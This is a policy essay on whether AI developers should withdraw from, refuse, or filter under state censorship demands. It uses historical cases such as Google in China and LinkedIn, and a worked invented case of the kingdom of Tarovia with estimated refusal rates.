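A developer that will not carry out a restriction can withdraw from the market or keep offering the unrestricted service until the state blocks it. Both options may leave local users without the service, but they differ in who cuts users off and what the company risks.

### What the guidance expects before a company leaves

Under the United Nations commentary on Principle 19, a company should consider leaving if it has too little leverage and can't get more. Ruggie placed this advice after discussing companies that are only linked to a harm. A developer that filters political speech contributes to the harm itself, so any justification for the filter has to come from Principle 23, not from the influence the developer hopes to gain by staying.

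The UN human rights office (OHCHR) gave more detailed advice in *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023). The paper covers authoritarian regimes as well as wars, according to Al-Nashif (*UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights speaking at Responsible Business*, 2024). The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Responsible disengagement* notes that it also covers countries whose laws require restrictions on expression. OHCHR warns that a company that leaves a country under public pressure may improve its reputation without improving anything for the people who live there.

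*The Business of Leaving*, by B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for companies to leave Russia, draws two further points from the paper. Companies often have little leverage over governments responsible for egregious violations. And paying taxes to such a government does not normally involve a company in its abuses, unless the company is a very large taxpayer and the violations are gross. The problem for a developer in a repressive country is therefore usually what the government makes it do to its users, rather than its presence there.

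The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies describe leaving as a last resort. According to the Ethical Trading Initiative, leaving is appropriate under the guidelines in three situations: attempts to reduce the harm have failed, the harm is too severe for the company to stay, or there is no feasible way to reduce it.

### Questions to ask in order

No UN body has written a procedure for AI developers deciding whether to withdraw. The following questions adapt existing guidance, most of which concerns factories, suppliers and war zones.

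1. Does the demand fail the three-part test? If it passes, the developer has no human-rights reason to leave.
2. Would the developer have to carry out the restriction itself? If a local customer has added the filter, the developer can end that one contract and stay in the country.
3. Can the developer end its own part without leaving? It might drop the feature that officials object to, or refuse the order and keep operating.
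4. Can it change the government's conduct? The Ethical Trading Initiative's decision tree covers a company's own influence, then influence through another body, then joint action. A developer could negotiate its licence, ask its home government for help, or protest together with other developers.
5. How severe is the harm? The more severe it is, the less time the developer should give the government to change course.
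6. Who would suffer if the developer left, and what would they use instead? It should ask users and local rights groups, because its sales staff have an interest in the answer.
7. Can it leave safely? It needs a plan for employees, stored conversations and business customers.
8. If it stays, what would make it leave later? It should set a review date, keep trying to reduce the harm, and accept the legal and reputational consequences.

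Companies have often skipped the sixth question. B4Ukraine argues that many of those that stayed in Russia after 2022 said that leaving would cause harm but did not properly investigate whether it would. In March 2022, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre sent questions about due diligence to 400 companies with operations or investments in Russia or Ukraine, and only 43 gave even partial answers. A developer that calls its chatbot essential to local students should be able to show what those students would use without it.

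Telenor, a Norwegian telephone company, faced the seventh question in Myanmar. After the 2021 coup, it decided to leave, partly because the military wanted it to activate equipment for intercepting communications. In 2022, it sold its local business, including records on about 18 million customers, to a group that included a Burmese company with reported links to the military. Activists had begged it not to transfer the records. An AI developer is usually better placed, because it can close a chatbot without selling a network. But to protect users, it has to keep their conversations outside the country from the start and delete what it can before announcing its departure.

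### Google's exit from filtered search

Google decided to stop censoring its Chinese search engine, Google.cn, after a cyberattack. On 12 January 2010, the company disclosed that attackers in China had targeted it and more than twenty other American companies. It had also found evidence that outsiders were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human-rights activists. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google attributed its decision to these attacks and to China's efforts over the previous year to restrict online speech further.

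Google and Chinese officials held talks for two months without result. The officials told Google that self-censorship was a legal requirement and not open to negotiation. Publicly, they said Google could remain on the same terms as everyone else. According to IT Pro's *Timeline*, a vice minister, Miao Wei, said the company was "welcome to stay" if it obeyed Chinese law.

On 22 March, Google began redirecting mainland users to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Google spokesman Peter Barron told the free-expression group Index on Censorship that an unfiltered Google.cn would have broken Chinese law, but that Chinese censorship law did not apply to the servers in Hong Kong. The company kept its research staff in China and planned to keep a sales team there. It stated that executives in the United States had made the decision,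 so that nobody would hold employees in China responsible.

JURIST's *Google stops censoring China search results after legal dispute* (2010) reports that the Chinese government accused Google of having "violated its written promise" and began blocking results from the Hong Kong site. Human Rights First's *Google and China* reports more precisely that users could still reach the Hong Kong site, but the government continued to censor some results. The American rights group had first reported that the change made uncensored searching harder for people in China, but it retracted that conclusion.

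Google stopped censoring its results, so the state had to censor them itself. Mainland users gained much less from the move. Google handled roughly a third of Chinese searches beforehand, but its share then shrank while that of Baidu, which filtered its results, grew. By mid-2014, China was blocking nearly all of Google's services. The Chinese government did not relax its rules, and Microsoft continued to run a filtered version of Bing.

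### Google's plan to return, and LinkedIn's departure

In 2017, Google started work on a new censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. The news site The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018. The prototype left out websites that China blocks and returned nothing for some blacklisted searches, and later reports said it linked searches to users' phone numbers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the work that October by saying the company could answer more than 99% of queries, though the rest would presumably have included the searches that mattered most to a dissident.

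About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about such projects, and several resigned. In an open letter during the dispute, some employees wrote that they had joined Google partly because of its earlier stand against Chinese censorship. In July 2019, Google executive Karan Bhatia told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. Google's 2010 exit had not deterred China, but eight years later it made a return harder to justify to staff.

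LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, entered China in 2014 and agreed to hide content the government prohibited. In March 2021, it suspended new registrations there, reportedly after regulators told it to control political content more tightly. That autumn, it hid the profiles of several American journalists from users in China. In October, it announced it would close the service, citing "a significantly more challenging operating environment and greater compliance requirements".

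LinkedIn had complied for seven years, and the demands had grown. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that a company that stays will gradually gain influence. LinkedIn's explanation was also too vague to deter anyone, since the company did not name any order it had found unacceptable.

LinkedIn replaced its social network with an app that listed jobs and had no feed for sharing posts, which left little political content to censor. It closed that app in August 2023, citing competition and the economy. An AI developer could make a similar partial withdrawal by offering a coding assistant in a country where it won't offer a general chatbot. Local users would still get no help with politics, but the developer would not be favouring the government, and programmers would keep a useful tool.

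### Two AI developers that cut off access from China

OpenAI had never officially offered its models in mainland China, though many Chinese software developers used them through intermediaries. In June 2024, it warned some of those developers by email that it would block traffic from places it did not support, starting on 9 July. It said only that it was enforcing its list of supported countries.

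In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than 50% owned by companies from places where it does not offer its services, such as China, no matter where the company operates. Anthropic gave legal and security reasons, saying that governments could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to advance military projects or train rival models.

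Neither company said it was leaving because a government wanted its model to avoid political subjects, so these decisions are not precedents for withdrawing over a speech demand. They still have some of the same effects. For example, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore can lose access to Claude under Anthropic's rule even though no censor has made any demand of Anthropic.

The OpenAI case is also evidence of who replaces a developer that withdraws. Within days of the emails, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free use of their models to customers who switched. All three must follow China's content rules when they serve the mainland public.

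### What people do with uncensored information, and without it

What users lose when a developer leaves depends on what they would have done with the service. Chen and Yang's Beijing experiment, mentioned earlier, gives some indication. The researchers followed students for 18 months (1,800 of them, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*) and gave a randomly chosen group free use of a tool that bypasses the national firewall. Nearly half of that group never used it, and very few of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

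Encouraging students with a few months of quizzes on foreign news, which paid some of them for correct answers, had a lasting effect. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

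The students passed on only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put this result and the low demand into a simple model and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens got free access to the uncensored internet. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to reduce censorship have to consider demand as well as supply, and "need to tell people where to look."

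Students may need less encouragement to learn censored history from an unrestricted chatbot than from a foreign news site. To find foreign coverage of 1989, a student has to know that something is missing and which newspaper to open, but one who asks the chatbot about the history of Tiananmen Square may learn about the massacre without having looked for it. A developer that stays by filtering political answers removes the kind of information that changed the students' views. The experiment therefore supports keeping an uncensored service within reach more than it supports offering a censored one. Its participants were students in Beijing, who may be unlike most users elsewhere.

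By contrast, the Instagram block suddenly removed a popular service, and Hobbs and Roberts found that it drew many users to other banned sites. They compared millions of actions by social media users in China before and after 29 September 2014, when the block began as protests grew in Hong Kong. About half of the Instagram users they tracked in mainland China kept using it, which now required a virtual private network (VPN). One VPN app rose overnight from outside the thousand most downloaded iPhone apps in China to the top ten.

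Even in the best-known example of censorship backfiring, half of the users lost access to the service.

The backlash might be weaker for a chatbot. Instagram's users had friends and photographs there that no Chinese app could replace, while someone who loses a foreign chatbot can get much the same help with homework from a domestic one. People also make an effort to keep a service only once they are used to it, so a developer that never enters a market shouldn't expect any backlash. Instagram also still accepted Chinese users who connected through a VPN. A departing developer that requires a foreign phone number and payment card would shut out many such users.

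In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI made it unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the use of tools for bypassing blocks rose significantly, as measured by Google searches and by traffic on Tor, a network that hides users' locations. So people will try to regain access to a chatbot they rely on. But Italians did not risk punishment for doing so, and the dispute had nothing to do with political speech.

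### Is it better to leave?

The most certain benefit of withdrawal is that the developer stops taking part in the restrictions. Once it has left, it no longer blocks flyers, trains refusals into a national model or holds a list of users that the police might demand. When a binding law violates human rights, withdrawal is also the only course that fully satisfies the opening clause of Principle 23, under which companies should obey applicable laws and respect human rights. The developer breaks no local law, because it no longer operates there, and it doesn't restrict anyone on the state's behalf.

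Deterrence is much less certain. In theory, a government that expects developers to leave will hesitate before it demands a political filter, because its businesses and universities would lose a useful model. The threat's effect depends on whether the state has a substitute. China had Baidu in 2010 and has many capable AI developers now, so it can absorb the loss of any foreign company. A small country that depends on two or three foreign models would lose more from a joint departure, but that dependence also means its citizens would suffer most. The Ethical Trading Initiative warns that when several companies leave at once, the combined harm can be severe even if each exit alone would do little.

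The argument about dissidents is strongest where a filter is narrow. An opposition group may use a chatbot to translate documents, prepare accounts or draft a letter to a foreign embassy, and it loses that help if the developer leaves. Its members might then turn to a domestic service, whose records the police can easily obtain. If the developer can keep their conversations abroad and refuse to hand them over, its departure makes them less safe and less informed. Otherwise, they may be safer without the chatbot.

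Whether compliant rivals make withdrawal pointless depends on how the products compare. If a foreign chatbot would answer most political questions and the local one answers none, users lose a good deal when the foreign one leaves. But the earlier comparison of Bing and Baidu found that Bing's political censorship rules were broader, so a foreign developer can't assume that its own filter would be lighter. It should test the local alternatives before making that claim. The Guiding Principles also don't excuse a developer's own contribution on the grounds that a rival would do the same work, since every company in the market could make that argument.

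The BIICL research on conflicting laws found that some companies comply while also trying to use their leverage. This is reasonable when a developer can point to results, such as orders it has narrowed or court cases it has won. Staying to argue made sense in India, where the ministry softened its advisory. Google and LinkedIn both tried for years in China, but the rules were stricter when they left than when they arrived. A developer that has contested several orders and changed none of them has good evidence that it lacks leverage.

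A developer should withdraw immediately if the only lawful way to stay is to identify users who face prison for what they asked, present official falsehoods as fact, or build the restriction into the model that people in every country use.

The decision to withdraw is easier before a developer enters a country, because nobody there depends on the service yet. Google's Dragonfly project ended before launch, so no Chinese users lost a service.

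### Refusing, and waiting for the block

A developer can also refuse the order and keep its service running. Google's redirect to Hong Kong was partly this kind of refusal, because Google knew the government could block the site "at any time" and published a daily list of which services people in China could reach.

In April 2017, Turkey blocked every language edition of Wikipedia after the site did not remove material linking the Turkish state to militant groups in Syria. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, refused to censor it and challenged the block in court. In December 2019, Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression, and access returned the following month. Readers in Turkey went almost three years without easy access, but they got back the whole encyclopaedia. If the foundation had withdrawn voluntarily, it would have had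 no block to challenge.

The same policy has not worked in China, where the government has blocked all language editions of Wikipedia since 2019 and no court is likely to overturn the decision.

Refusal has several advantages over withdrawal. People keep the unrestricted service until the government blocks it, and afterwards they can still reach it through a VPN if the developer allows VPN connections. The government has to cut off its own citizens openly, so it bears the political responsibility, as it should. Connections to a chatbot are encrypted, so a censor on the network can't remove one subject from the conversations and has to block the whole service or nothing. The government may decide not to block it, since it may hesitate to take a popular tool away from its businesses.

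However, refusal may be illegal. Google could describe its Hong Kong service as "entirely legal", but China's Interim Measures now apply to generative AI services based abroad. A developer that refuses a valid order puts human rights above the law in a conflict that Principle 23 does not clearly settle. It should publish its reasons and appeal where it can.

Officials who can't punish the company may punish people they can reach. Before refusing a demand, a developer should move employees who could face arrest out of the country and warn local businesses that use its model, because the state may fine them or suddenly cut them off. Where the police treat possession of a forbidden app as a crime, the developer should also warn users before they sign up and let them erase all traces of the app from their phones. If local employees can't leave safely, an orderly withdrawal is the better choice.

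## How do the four responses compare on one concrete demand?

In this invented case, the kingdom of Tarovia has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its criminal code punishes insults to the monarch with up to ten years in prison, and its courts convict several dozen people a year. Its communications ministry emails a foreign AI developer that has 5 million users in Tarovia and 200 million elsewhere. The ministry gives the developer 30 days to make its model refuse all criticism of the royal family, for every user in the world. Otherwise, the ministry will block the service.

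The developer runs the model on its own computers abroad and has never published the weights. It has six employees in Tarovia, whom nobody has threatened, and the ministry has not asked for any user's name.

### Working through the 30 days

The email has no signature and cites no law, so the developer asks for a written order, as the Global Network Initiative's guidelines recommend. A signed order arrives on the fourth day. Its only legal basis is the insult law, which does not cover criticism of matters such as the palace budget and does not apply to foreigners outside Tarovia. Most of the demand therefore has no basis even in Tarovian law. The developer can point this out and ask the ministry which law supports the parts that the insult law does not cover.

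The developer then applies the three-part test to insults within Tarovia, the part of the demand that the law does cover. Protecting the king's personal reputation is a permitted aim. But the ministry has identified no threat, and under the Covenant an insult to a public figure does not by itself justify a penalty, so this part fails too.

By complying, the developer would contribute to the harm, which would be gravest for people in urgent need, such as a woman whose brother is in custody over a post. Extending the restriction to everyone would also affect exiles and foreign journalists. The ministry isn't asking the developer to help with a gross abuse such as torture, so under Principle 23 the developer should honour users' rights as far as circumstances allow.

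The developer could withstand losing the 2.4% of its users who are Tarovian, so it can't credibly claim that refusing is impossible. It has some leverage, because Tarovian businesses use the model and would complain about a block. It can also ask a Tarovian court to suspend the deadline, and find out whether other developers have received the same order. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) expects its members to encourage direct contact between governments, and it offers them a confidential advisory forum. But its paper *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* concedes that even principled companies and coordinated advocacy may not change a government's demands. The developer should therefore decide well before the thirtieth day what it will do if the ministry doesn't change its demand.

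### How many requests would each response refuse?

A rough estimate of the developer's traffic helps to compare the responses. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or roughly 110 messages per user per month. If the invented developer's users each send 100 a month, it receives 500 million requests a month from Tarovia and 20 billion from elsewhere.

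Estimates of the share of chatbot requests that are political vary widely. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released, found that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Zu found 3.9% in 4.3 million public conversations with several chatbots, using a broader definition that includes help with official documents. Neither figure describes all chatbot users. The calculation below uses 0.5%. Using Zu's figure would make every number in the table almost eight times as large.

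The next assumptions are guesses. Suppose the royal family is the subject of 4% of political requests in Tarovia and 0.1% of those elsewhere. That gives 100,000 requests a month from Tarovia and another 100,000 from the rest of the world. Suppose also that one in five asks for criticism, and the rest are harmless requests on related topics, such as questions about the succession or requests to summarise a trial. Zu found that people ask chatbots for political information and drafting far more often than they state opinions, so harmless requests would probably outnumber critical ones.

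The error rates come from an experiment in *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. The researchers tested it on 1,539 pairs of closely related requests, one to refuse and one to answer. The model refused 92% of the manipulative requests but also 33% of the harmless ones. After the researchers added similar pairs to its training, it refused 88% of the manipulative requests and only 4% of the harmless ones.

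The table applies these rates to requests about the royal family, on the assumption that a filter is as accurate as the better-trained model. In the last row, the developer reads the order narrowly and filters only insults, which are assumed to make up a quarter of the critical requests.

| Restriction | Refused abroad, per month | Harmless requests refused in Tarovia | Critical requests refused in Tarovia |
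|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal, without paired examples | 44,800 | 26,400 | 18,400 |
| Trained refusal, with paired examples | 20,800 | 3,200 | 17,600 |
| Global filter | 20,800 | 3,200 | 17,600 |
| Local filter, all criticism | 0 | 3,200 | 17,600 |
| Local filter, insults only | 0 | 3,200 | 5,000 |

Assuming no other country bans criticism of Tarovia's king, every refusal in the column for users abroad blocks a lawful request. A global filter is no better than a well-trained refusal here, because with either one the developer applies Tarovian law to 200 million people outside Tarovia. The filter's only advantage is that it is easier to remove. To spare people abroad, the developer has to limit the filter to Tarovia.

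The number of harmless requests refused in Tarovia is probably too high, because López-Ávila and colleagues deliberately chose neighbours that were hard to tell apart. The figures for users abroad depend heavily on how often those users ask about the royal family. If they asked a tenth as often, a global filter would refuse about 2,000 of their requests a month instead of 20,800.

Training also carries a risk that the table leaves out. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model only on political requests it should refuse, the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that it refused rose from 2% to 74%. Most everyday requests don't sound dangerous, but if the new training made the developer's model refuse just one in every 100,000 of its 20.5 billion monthly requests, users would lose 205,000 answers a month, about five times the total for a well-trained refusal in the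 table.

If the developer refuses the order, people in Tarovia keep getting answers unless the ministry blocks the chatbot. A block would leave up to 500 million requests a month unanswered, although some people would get around it and many would turn to another chatbot. Withdrawal would cause the same loss, but with certainty, because it doesn't depend on the ministry.

### Which responses can the developer combine?

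The developer should commit at once to keeping the restriction out of the weights, because doing so is compatible with all the other responses. It must still choose between filtering, refusing and leaving, which will determine what Tarovians get. It can't do all three with one product at the same time, but it can do them in sequence or respond differently to different parts of the demand. For instance, it could refuse to restrict anyone abroad and filter insults in Tarovia with a notice.

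On these facts, the developer should refuse the whole order for now, appeal, and tell Tarovian users that a block may be coming. The demand fails the three-part test, and no employee is in danger. Withdrawal would be premature because it would cut off 5 million people whom the ministry may never block. The Global Network Initiative also calls for a human rights impact assessment before a company leaves a market where free expression is poorly protected, and the developer would struggle to complete one in 30 days.

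The ministry could reply that an elected parliament passed the insult law, that most Tarovians support it, and that every local newspaper has to obey it. This is a serious argument for applying the law to chatbots in Tarovia. If a Tarovian court accepted the argument and limited the order to insults within the country, the developer would face a much harder choice.

### How the answer changes with the facts

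Suppose that a court, instead of the ministry, orders the developer to stop the chatbot from writing calls to attack polling stations in one province. The election is two weeks away, and such attacks have already begun there. This order can pass the three-part test, so the developer should comply by adding a local filter and a notice, and remove the filter when the order expires.

It still has to watch the filter closely, because people ask more about politics near elections. Free Systems estimates that primaries raised the political share of Claude conversations by about 20% in the American states that held them. A similar rise would bring Tarovia's political requests to 3 million a month. If the filter wrongly blocked one in 1,000, about 1,400 people would lose a lawful answer during the two weeks, and restoring it after the vote would be too late for some of them. The requests may also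 become more heated. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election, Americans' political conversations with chatbots became more opinionated and emotional. A filter tuned in a quiet month could misclassify such requests as incitement.

An informal call would justify much less. The Global Network Initiative's *Rights-Respecting Responses to Government Demands* describes a similar call in an invented country, Genovia. An official telephones a social network's local office and demands that it remove posts organising a protest and hand over data about one user. The employee asks for a written request, but the official claims there is no time, so the employee refers the matter to a team of senior managers. If a Tarovian official only telephoned, the developer would have no order to appeal and no legal basis to examine. Unless Tarovian law permits spoken orders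 in an emergency, the developer should record the call, repeat its request for a document and leave the service unchanged. Even a local filter would then be the kind of voluntary restriction that the Initiative's members promise not to accept.

The answer changes most if the police threaten to arrest the six employees. In Genovia, the law requires a company to appoint a resident compliance officer, whom the government can hold liable if the company disobeys. If the developer had a similar officer in Tarovia, it could reasonably install a local filter to gain time, move its employees and their families out of the country, and then remove the filter or withdraw. It should privately set a date for doing so when it installs the filter, because a temporary concession can easily become permanent. If the employees cannot leave, the developer may have to keep the filter for longer. The threat doesn't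 justify changing the shared weights, which would still contain the restriction after the employees were safe. The ministry may well demand that change anyway, and the developer would then have to weigh the safety of six identifiable people against a smaller harm to many others. Closing the service in Tarovia might satisfy the police, but the developer should consult people who know them before relying on that.

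If the developer had published the model's weights, the ministry would achieve little by blocking the developer's website, because Tarovians who had already downloaded the model could keep running it. Retraining the next version to add the restriction would not change those copies, but it would harm people abroad who adopted the new version. The case for refusing is therefore stronger than with a closed model. The developer could still filter its own hosted chatbot in Tarovia. Local companies running the model would receive their own orders, and if one of them added a filter, the developer would at most be linked to the harm. Withdrawal would have less effect than with a closed model, because the model would stay in use after the developer left.

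One of the main reasons for accepting a local filter is that users learn of the restriction and can look elsewhere. A secrecy order removes that reason, so the developer should contest the secrecy separately. Governments sometimes relax such rules. The Global Network Initiative's *New Limits on US Government “Gag Orders”* (2017) welcomed US Justice Department guidance that would let companies tell users sooner about federal demands for their data. If the Tarovian court upheld permanent secrecy, the developer should refuse to filter, or leave. A short secrecy order during the investigation of a planned attack would be easier to accept, as long as the developer could tell users afterwards.

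### Where two careful people could disagree

Suppose the court rejects the worldwide demand but upholds an order against insults within Tarovia, and the ministry again threatens a block. Two advisers to the developer agree that the order still fails the three-part test.

One adviser reads Principle 23 as a duty to find the least harmful way to stay, and so would install the narrow filter with a notice. By the estimates above, the filter would stop 8,200 requests a month, whereas a block would affect 500 million. Even if the ministry were only 1% likely to carry out its threat, Tarovians would lose an expected 5 million answers a month if the developer rejected the demand.

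The other adviser would refuse. She points out that counting requests favours the filter on almost any plausible numbers, because it treats help with a spreadsheet as equal to help with a satire of the king. The Guiding Principles, she adds, rule out offsetting one against the other. She also doubts that a company with almost 98% of its users elsewhere has done everything "possible" if it gives in to protect the remaining 2%.

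The Global Network Initiative's *Censorship via Automated Platforms* raises the concern that automated censorship systems may come to cover more types of content, and more authorities, than first intended. The second adviser expects this in Tarovia, while the first thinks a published limit would hold. They may also disagree about how much Tarovians could learn from local chatbots after a block, and the developer can test this.

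Even with better predictions, the advisers could disagree about how much weight to give the company's own part in censorship. The Global Network Initiative treats entering or leaving a country as each company's independent decision, and its Genovia exercise describes leaving as sometimes reasonable but likely to make users more vulnerable. The advisers could still agree on a trial in which the developer would run the narrow filter for six months, publish how many answers it blocked, and remove it if the ministry asked to block another subject or learn a user's name.
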